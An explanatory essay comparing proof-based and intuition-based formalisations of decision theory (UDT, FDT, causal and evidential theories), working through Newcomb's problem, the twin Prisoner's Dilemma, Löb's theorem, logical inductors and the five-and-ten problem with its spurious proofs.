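# Proof-based and intuition-based formalisations of decision theory, and what each can show about how agents behave

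## Choosing when your choice is the output of an algorithm

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In most textbook problems, a choice matters only through the effects of the chosen act. Other problems are more complicated because someone has already predicted the choice, or because a second agent reasons the same way and will reach the same conclusion. Philosophers and computer scientists who study these problems often treat the agent as an algorithm, a fixed procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an action. They then ask what would follow if the algorithm returned one action instead of another.

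Researchers have formalised that question in two main ways. In a proof-based formalisation, the agent acts on what it can prove, in a fixed formal system, about its own action and the consequences. In an intuition-based formalisation, the agent acts on probabilities for what would be true if its algorithm gave a certain output. The same decision problem can have different outcomes in the two settings, and neither setting describes a human being. What either can show about how agents behave has to be worked out case by case, mostly from two old problems.

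### Two standard problems

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent can take both of two boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has now left, and box B is already full or empty.

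Whatever box B holds, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than taking only box B. This is true even though people who take only box B tend to leave rich, which looks like a good reason to do the same.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are in units of utility, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
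|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is played only once, so nobody can retaliate later, and each player cares only about their own payoff. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* for a special case in which the players are identical deterministic programs and both know it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a dilemma between two such twins is Newcomb's problem, with the other twin as the predictor.

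### What the theories advise

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from the explanatory website Arbital, points out that almost everyone in this debate accepts that an agent should maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that action and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. People in the debate disagree about what "given that action" means.

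Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential agent values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes one box. One-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. A causal agent assigns a probability *p* to box B being full, and *p* stays the same whatever the agent does. It values one-boxing at *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, let *p* be the causal agent's probability that the twin cooperates. The causal agent values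 cooperating at 2*p* and defecting at 2*p* + 1, so it defects. The evidential agent values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates.

EDT seems to do best so far, but it does badly when smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The standard evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though giving up doesn't prevent cancer. Some philosophers have modified EDT so that its agents smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these agents also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

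In updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), an agent weighs an option by supposing that its decision algorithm outputs that option everywhere the algorithm runs. Two copies of a program must make the same choice, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, so the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in much the same position as a twin, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the agent smokes.

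UDT came first. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asked the reader to imagine being a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. What S returns affects any program that calls S, and any program that calls a different subroutine whose outputs always match those of S. Dai counted both kinds of effect among the consequences of the choice.

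The agent is also "updateless", meaning that it does not begin by discarding the possibilities that its observations rule out. This matters in a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will rescue them only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. On arrival, causal and evidential agents would see nothing to gain by paying, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them behind. An updateless agent pays because paying is part of the policy that gets it rescued. The form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also selects whole policies, and the two theories overlap heavily.

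### Supposing what mathematics rules out

When the agent is a deterministic program, both theories have difficulty evaluating the choices it doesn't make. Call the agent's program A(), and let U() be a world program that runs A() and returns the agent's utility. If neither program takes an input or uses randomness, the output of each is a mathematical fact. Suppose A() one-boxes. To judge that choice, we would like to know what U() would have returned if A() had two-boxed. But "A() two-boxes" is mathematically false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. So "if A() two-boxes, then U() returns 1,000" and "if A() two-boxes, then U() returns a billion" are both true.

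Vladimir Slepnev, who did much of the early work on proof-based decision theory, wrote in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that in a deterministic universe, it is true that the action not taken would have made Santa appear. If the universe is also computable, one can prove it.

Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. People seem able to reason about counterpossibles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) observes that a mathematician, asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, will mention non-modular elliptic curves rather than reply that everything follows. But Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for such reasoning that was fit for use in decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares simply give the agent a graph of what depends on its algorithm's output, and they concede that working out such a graph from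 observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that it instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option", which involves no contradiction because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related move, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine that function behaving differently from how it does. It isn't clear that this objection applies to Schwarz's proposal, since he would also drop the assumption that the agent follows FDT. Still, his proposal helps less when A() and U() are fully specified, because the source code is then part of the problem and A() can't be a different kind of agent.

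### Proof, estimate and two senses of "intuition"

The proof-based response is to let the agent use only those conditionals that it can prove. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010) describes an agent that can read its own source code and the world's, and that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() returns this action, then U() returns this utility". Because the model is fully specified, a claim about what the agent will do can itself be a theorem. But hardly anything in ordinary life is provable in this sense. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle in general. They offer it as a definition of good choice and don't claim that anyone could run it. Slepnev's aims were similar. In the slides for *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he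 says that neither modelling human decisions nor building efficient algorithms is really a goal for him. According to Arbital, there are also "weird edge cases" in which the proof formalism fails to capture the intended kind of supposition.

The intuition-based response goes back to Dai's original proposal. No real agent sees every logical consequence of its choice, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. The agent then uses those beliefs to maximise expected utility. Dai left open how the subroutine works, and the use of expected utility was also a placeholder. This approach covers more cases, since the agent can reason about a player who is merely similar to it, or a predictor who is often right. But the agent's behaviour depends on what the subroutine (later writers say "module") returns. One commenter on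 Slepnev's post thought that any guarantee would require assumptions about the module that human mathematical intuition does not satisfy. An entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where most of this exchange took place, defines *ambient decision theory* as a variant of UDT with first-order logic in place of the module.

"Intuition" also has another meaning in this literature. Philosophers often test a theory against their sense that a certain choice is plainly right or plainly mad, which can be called a verdict intuition. Schwarz relies on one when he calls FDT's advice in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma "insane". A mathematical intuition module estimates what would be true if the algorithm returned a given output. This estimate is not a judgement about whether the choice is sensible, and even a good estimate might lead to a choice that many people find absurd.

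Intuitions about the right choice can also be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Parfit's hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. They argue that the two problems have the same structure, because in each a predictor grants a large benefit only to an agent who will afterwards give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second.

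### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so sentences of PA can describe what programs do. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, and the proof amounts to checking a record of the run. Proofs can be encoded as numbers too, so sentences of PA can also describe what PA proves.

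Write □P for "P has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts PA will accept this for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves the formula only when it proves P itself, so it does not prove the formula for any sentence P that it can neither prove nor refute. If P is "0 = 1", the formula is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it also proves that 0 = 1.

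The proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason inside PA. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. "L is provable" is also provable, since PA can check a proof of L. Together these give a proof of P, so P is true by the assumption. PA has therefore proved that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA then also proves that L is provable, and P follows.

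It is odd that P is a theorem when the only reason given to believe it was the conditional that P holds if it is provable.

### Logical uncertainty and the logical inductor

Proofs take time to find, and an agent often has to act without them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a person who knows a computer's full program but is unsure of its output. The input may have come from a coin toss the person did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the person has not worked out the digit. The person would have to see the coin to resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but could resolve the second, called logical uncertainty, by reasoning alone.

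Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Every statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them day by day. Garrabrant and colleagues define it through a betting market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability that day, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process releases theorems. For example, on day *n* it might release every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n*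 characters.

The traders in this market are strategies that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. In one example, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each. It sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each and one share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about sums of primes, at 98 cents. The trades have a net cost of $2.47 and make sense for someone who knows arithmetic and thinks the market is too confident about the conjecture. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

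A market in logical sentences needs a way to measure a trader's profit on sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, prices would only reflect how likely a sentence is to be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Undecidable sentences can then keep probabilities above zero, and in the limit the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

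The market also has to price sentences about its own prices, such as one that is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

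Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. It learns patterns among logical claims before those claims are proved. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, for example, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7. This makes it the most developed candidate here for the role that Dai gave to mathematical intuition. But its guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to set in, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also cannot direct its computation towards the sentences that matter for a decision. As for whether it gives reasonable answers to counterpossible questions, Garrabrant and colleagues call the case "interesting but unclear".

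## Newcomb's problem solved by proof and by estimate

An agent that searches for proofs and an agent that estimates probabilities will both take only box B if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect. They reach that choice by different calculations, and the difference matters once the predictor makes mistakes.

### Wei Dai's UDT1

Dai now calls his 2009 theory UDT1, because he later proposed a version, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, lists what someone must specify to build a UDT1 agent:

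- a sequence of programs that the agent cares about, one of which may be the physical universe
- the inputs X that the agent might receive and the outputs Y that it might return
- for each program, its possible execution histories, meaning complete records of how it might run
- a utility function U, which gives a value to every combination E of histories (one history per program)
- a mathematical intuition module M

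The module takes an input, an output and a combination of histories. It returns M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as described in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. When the agent receives X, it computes the following for every possible Y:

EU(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

It then returns the output with the highest total.

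Newcomb's problem needs only one program, a world that contains the agent, the predictor and the boxes. That world can run in four ways. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a sensible module would return these probabilities:

| Output | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | 0.99 (agent gets $1,000,000) | 0.01 (agent gets $0) |
| **Two-box** | 0.01 (agent gets $1,001,000) | 0.99 (agent gets $1,000) |

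The expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the UDT1 agent takes one box. An evidential agent gets the same figures by conditioning on its act, whereas the UDT1 agent supposes that a program returns "one-box" on this input.

The choice depends on only two numbers from the module: the probability *q*₁ that box B is full if the algorithm returns "one-box", and the probability *q*₂ that it is full if the algorithm returns "two-box". One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*₁, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q*₂ plus $1,000, so the agent one-boxes whenever *q*₁ exceeds *q*₂ by more than 0.001. If the module returned 0.5 for both, a UDT1 agent would take both boxes, as a causal agent does.

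Dai's first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent has seen the coin land heads. Dai writes the predictor as a function inside the world program, and the agent inspects that function to work out how accurate it is. With these stakes, handing over the money is best if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. The agent still counts what happens on tails because it never removes that branch from its expected-utility calculation.

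The agent still learns in ordinary cases without this updating step. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the agent gives the same answers as a Bayesian who updates after every draw.

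### The proof-search agent

In Slepnev's approach, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is a short program. Action 1 is one-boxing and action 2 is two-boxing.

```
def U():
    box_A = 1000
    if A() == 1:              # the predictor's step
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    if A() == 1:              # the agent's step
        return box_B
    return box_A + box_B
```

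The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*", then returns the action with the highest *u* it found.

Two of these theorems follow from the code of U() without knowing how A() works: if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000, and if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000. The search will find both unless the length limit is very tight.

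The agent would two-box only if it also found a proof that two-boxing yields at least $1,000,000. If it found one, it would two-box, so "A() = 2" would be true, and PA would have proved that U() returns at least 1,000,000 when U() in fact returns 1,000. If everything PA proves is true, no such proof exists, and the agent one-boxes. Slepnev argues more generally that the theorem the agent acts on has to be correct, because the agent makes the theorem's premise true by acting.

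Someone studying the agent can make this argument, but the agent can't. To prove that it will one-box, the agent would have to prove that its search will find nothing better. That requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. It helps that the agent can't prove what it will choose, because an agent that had proved "A() is not 2" could then prove that two-boxing yields any sum.

Slepnev was unhappy with the length limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he calls it a magic constant that nothing in the world program determines. He and Nesov replaced it with a halting oracle, which the agent uses to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent follows three steps:

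1. If PA proves, for some action *a*, that A() does not return *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a value *u* such that PA proves "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*". Give up if some action has no such value.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

The counterintuitive first step protects the agent from spurious proofs, the self-fulfilling kind that *UDT with Known Search Order* derives with Löb's theorem. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would prove that A() does not return 1, since both values can't hold if it does. By step 1, A() would then return 1, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, each action therefore has exactly one provable value, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. More generally, the agent returns whichever action PA proves to be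 best, if there is one.

In the program above, the predictor and the agent both call A(), so the link between them is easy to see. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) considers a version in which the predictor runs a different program, A2(), that always gives the same output as A(). If this world is described as a function of the agent's action alone, changing the action leaves A2() as it was, so two boxes always pay $1,000 more than one and the agent two-boxes. Nesov therefore gives the agent a world program with no variables, and the agent must work out where its output makes a difference. If it can prove that A() and A2() always give the same output, it can derive both theorems as before. Nesov called this "ambient control", because an agent can affect the world from any place where something follows from its output. The name "ambient decision theory" comes from this term.

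The proof-search agent can fail when it is better at predicting than its predictor. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a model in which the agent's formal system proves that one-boxing yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. Two-boxing may be the right choice there, since the agent doesn't know that the predictor's formal system is consistent. The result is still worrying, because the agent compares its options using only the conditional that discourages one-boxing.

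### A predictor who is sometimes wrong

With a 99% accurate predictor, "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" is no longer a theorem, because box B may be empty. The proof-based agent can still solve the problem if the modeller writes the error into the program. One way is to define two worlds. In U_right(), the predictor fills box B if A() returns 1. In U_wrong(), she fills it if A() returns 2. The agent's utility is then:

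U() = 0.99 × U_right() + 0.01 × U_wrong()

PA proves that U() = 990,000 if A() = 1, and that U() = 11,000 if A() = 2. UDT1 gives the same totals. Dai had already allowed for a sum of this kind by letting an agent that isn't sure which program is its universe put a probability on each one, as long as it cares about what happens in each program independently of the others.

In UDT1 the 0.99 is the module's estimate, but in the proof-based version the modeller puts it into the program as a fixed weight. This makes little difference if the agent knows how the predictor works, for example that the predictor runs a copy of A() and then reverses the result 1% of the time. But in the version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent knows only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time on similar occasions. The agent can't prove from that record what the predictor has done this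 time, since the predictor might be right about everybody except agents who search for proofs. Before writing down the weighted sum, the modeller must decide, without help from proof, that the predictor's errors are unrelated to how this agent reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein say that their proof-based version has trouble in any environment that involves chance, because it can find the best action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome. They would like an agent that maximises expected utility given the logical fact that A() = *a*. But when A() returns something else, "A() = *a*" has probability zero, and ordinary probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero.

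Nesov relates the two approaches by how much logical uncertainty an agent expects. If it expects almost complete logical transparency, its mathematical intuition adds nothing to the logical axioms. The transparency can't be complete, because the agent would then know its own output and couldn't suppose a different one without contradiction. When the predictor is perfect and the agent can read her code, its intuition module gives probability 1 to a full box after "one-box" and probability 1 to an empty box after "two-box". The expected-utility sum then only compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, which is all that the proof-search agent does. When the agent expects to be uncertain about logic, the module's probabilities act much like a prior distribution.

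### Why some prefer proof and others estimate

Slepnev preferred proof because he wanted a definition of optimisation. A reader suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random so that it could compare its options by conditional probability. Slepnev replied that a good solution should be "crisp" and shouldn't depend on the agent's "fuzzy reasoning abilities". He said researchers were trying to state mathematically what optimisation means, and were not yet trying to build a good optimiser.

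Other people can also check claims about a fully specified agent. In his post arguing about the halting oracle, Slepnev first wrote that the agent's formal system would be inconsistent if the agent returned an action it had provably ruled out. A reader named Misha pointed out that the system would only be unsound, meaning it would prove something false without necessarily contradicting itself, and Slepnev corrected the post. It is hard to imagine a similar correction to a claim about what an unspecified module would estimate.

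Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* says that one family of these agents, called modal agents, "will compile and run as code", and that simple simulations of them can reason about each other without falling into an infinite loop. Anyone could write Slepnev's original agent in an ordinary programming language, but when a commenter said that listing every proof would be too slow even for Newcomb's problem, Slepnev agreed that the whole thing was completely impractical.

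Dai uses estimates because any real agent's logical foresight is limited. This is especially true of people, who have no access to their own source code or anyone else's. Arbital describes a person's knowledge of other people's algorithms as "probabilistic at best", and concludes that people can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma nearly as easily as two programs that can read each other's code. It adds that people should still give these uncertain beliefs their proper weight in a decision. UDT1 can accommodate such a reasoner. As McAllister notes, Dai generally seems to assume that the module can read the source code of the programs it considers, but the formalism doesn't require this. The agent only has to know enough about the programs to assign probabilities to how they would run.

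The two sets of reasons do not conflict. Problems arise when someone treats a theorem about fully specified programs as a fact about agents who can only estimate, or treats a number they put into the module themselves as a discovery.

### FDT's causal graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares use neither proofs nor an unspecified module. Their agent has a probability distribution P and a graph G of what depends on what, with one node for the output of its own decision function. Given an observation *x*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of:

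E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*) ]

V is the agent's utility and E is an expectation. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one node of the graph to a chosen value, recalculates every node downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. The node's name refers to the model that contains it. This isn't circular, because the agent only needs a variable that stands for its output and doesn't have to know the value in advance.

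In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision function to the agent's act and to the prediction. When the agent sets its function's output to "one-box", the prediction changes with it (with 99% reliability), and the expected value is $990,000. A causal agent applies the same operator to the node for its physical act. The prediction isn't downstream of that node, so the contents of box B don't change and the causal agent two-boxes.

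Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred something more general, an operator that could take any logical sentence and produce the scenario in which it is true. Such an operator might give, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They didn't know how to define one, so they use a graph instead.

Dai prefers conditioning to graphs. He would have the agent condition on a logical statement, "this source code returns this output", much as an evidential agent conditions on its act, using a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logic. Nate Soares recalled that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Dai explained in comments on riceissa's LessWrong post *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019) that he found conditioning simpler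 and more elegant, and knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. He added that UDT had used conditioning from the start, and that people would wonder what had changed his mind if his name appeared on a paper built around causal reasoning. But he also said that the evidential approach has unresolved problems and that he was glad for others to explore the causal one.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument against conditioning. A rational agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But when she is deciding what to do, taking the $1 would leave her $99 worse off than taking the $100. An agent that conditions on its own choices risks confusing what a choice would be evidence of with what it would cause. This is a serious worry for Dai's approach,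 although it depends on what the agent already knows about its own reasons.

The graphs have a similar gap. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise that an opponent implements the same algorithm when the opponent's code is in another programming language or has been deliberately obscured. Even if all the copies are identified, it isn't clear how a change in one algorithm's output should affect another that is only correlated with it. Proof search avoids the first difficulty in principle, because finding a proof about the outcome involves identifying the agent wherever it appears in the world program, but in practice the agent may be unable to find such a proof.

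### What an unspecified module can justify

If nobody has specified how the module works, it may seem that UDT1 can be made to give any verdict by choosing the right probabilities. McAllister and Nesov argued about this on LessWrong, using a game that Dai had devised. Two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. They get a total of 20 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Dai moved to UDT1.1 because he thought UDT1 couldn't reliably solve this game.

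McAllister wrote down a mathematical intuition module with which a UDT1 agent wins. Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the strategies first and then supplied a module that recommended them. Nesov said one could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent does the right thing in any situation, or that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice.

McAllister replied that he was giving an existence proof. Someone could build a UDT1 agent with that module, and it would win Dai's game, so the formalism doesn't force UDT1 to fail. This is correct, but it doesn't show what any particular UDT1 agent will do.

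He then tried to narrow the choice of module without assuming which answers were right. He proposed three conditions:

- The module is certain about what would follow from each output.
- The agent really gets the utility it expects.
- If someone reached in and changed the agent's output on one input, events would unfold as the module had said they would.

McAllister went through the cases and found that, in Dai's game, every module that meets all three conditions makes the copies give different answers. Nesov objected to the first condition because nothing in the game determines which copy should say A, so a reasonable module would be uncertain. He also argued that a designer chooses one general procedure for the module and has to accept the probabilities it produces in each game.

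McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would work in general, and said he wouldn't be surprised by a game in which the third one excluded every winning module. Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs A2(), appears to be such a game. Suppose a module leads the agent to one-box, so that box B is full. If someone then changes only the output of A() to two-boxing, A2() still returns "one-box" and the agent gets $1,001,000. The third condition requires the module to predict that payoff for two-boxing, which reintroduces causal decision theory. But an agent with such a module would prefer two-boxing, so no module that meets the conditions leads to one-boxing.

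Another idea is to require the module to assign high probability only to true statements. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* showed that this isn't enough. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the module assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent chooses action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false. Slepnev concluded that a module can be both entirely truthful and "evil".

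The same can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a module estimates a 0% chance that box B is full if the agent one-boxes, and a 1% chance if it two-boxes. The agent always two-boxes and finds box B full 1% of the time, which matches the module's estimate. The estimate for one-boxing is wrong, but more trials would not expose the error because the agent never one-boxes.

A proof-based agent gives the modeller less room for this kind of adjustment, although the modeller still chooses the formal system, the form of the world program and, if the predictor is imperfect, the weights. The claim that a UDT1 agent one-boxes is incomplete without a reason to expect a module for which *q*₁ exceeds *q*₂ by more than 0.001.

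## The five-and-ten problem and proofs that make themselves true

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Nobody predicts its choice, and there is no other player. It should take the $10, but some agents that reason by proof take the $5, because they find a valid proof that if they take the $10, they get nothing.

### How the agent ends up with $5

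Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the problem as a world program that pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10:
        return 10
    if A() == 5:
        return 5
```

Their agent spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

"If A() = 5, then U() = *x*, and if A() = 10, then U() = *y*."

Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world program pays more for the $10, so one would expect the agent to find no such proof.

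Let P be the statement "If A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The second half looks false, but consider what would happen if P had a proof:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so the agent takes the $5.
3. A() is therefore 5 and U() is 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true, so the second half of P is true as well.

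So if PA proves P, then P is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can also prove the implication, □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, whereas this agent eventually stops searching. Versions of the theorem also hold for proofs of limited length, so the agent takes the $5 whenever its search is long enough. An agent with a shorter search would find nothing and take the $10 by default, so in this case more reasoning leads to a worse choice.

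PA also proves the sensible conditional "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". The two conditionals about the $10 don't contradict each other. Together they imply that A() is not 10, which is true. Slepnev's earlier argument that an agent of this kind always acts on a correct theorem still holds here, even though the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". Their agent takes the $10 by default but needs a proof to take the $5. An agent that treated the two actions more equally would look for any proof about what each action pays and then take the better one. Its choice would depend on which proofs it found first.

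### A malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev gave a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem on its own. Action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays 10.

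A proof can't contain a complete copy of itself, so Slepnev adds a program Q that generates the proof. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1 on receiving Q's output, it gets 5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, which it passes to the agent. If X has a proof, Q will find it, and the agent will check it, take action 1 and get 5. Both parts of X are then true, the second because the agent didn't do anything else. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

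Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help, because every step is valid. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't safely use just any proof searcher or mathematical intuition module, even one that returns only valid arguments.

The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that taking the 10 is better has to include this computation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't need to cover that branch. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may then take the 5. If the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, Slepnev adds, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and its behaviour alone would not reveal the problem.

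Searching for short proofs first is therefore an unreliable fix. It works for the simple world program above, where both payoffs follow almost immediately from the code, but it can fail for a program that provably does the same thing in a more complicated way.

A reader of Slepnev's post on the halting oracle suggested a more careful test, in which the agent would reject a conditional if the easiest way to prove it was to refute its antecedent or prove its consequent outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs, and nobody knew how to discuss that formally.

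### Doing what you have proved you won't do

The first step of Slepnev and Nesov's oracle agent is to take any action that PA proves the agent won't take. This blocks spurious proofs. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe". In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov says he worked out this "chicken rule" some months before he and Slepnev combined it with the oracle.

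The rule works here as it did in Newcomb's problem. If PA proved that taking the $10 pays nothing, the agent would take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. This argument assumes that PA is sound. It also assumes that the agent notices every relevant proof, which is why the agent has a halting oracle. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant points out that the chicken rule was designed for a system that contains every consequence of what it proves. An ordinary theorem prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever listing "I take the $5" separately. The rule then wouldn't apply, and the agent could still complete the Löbian argument.

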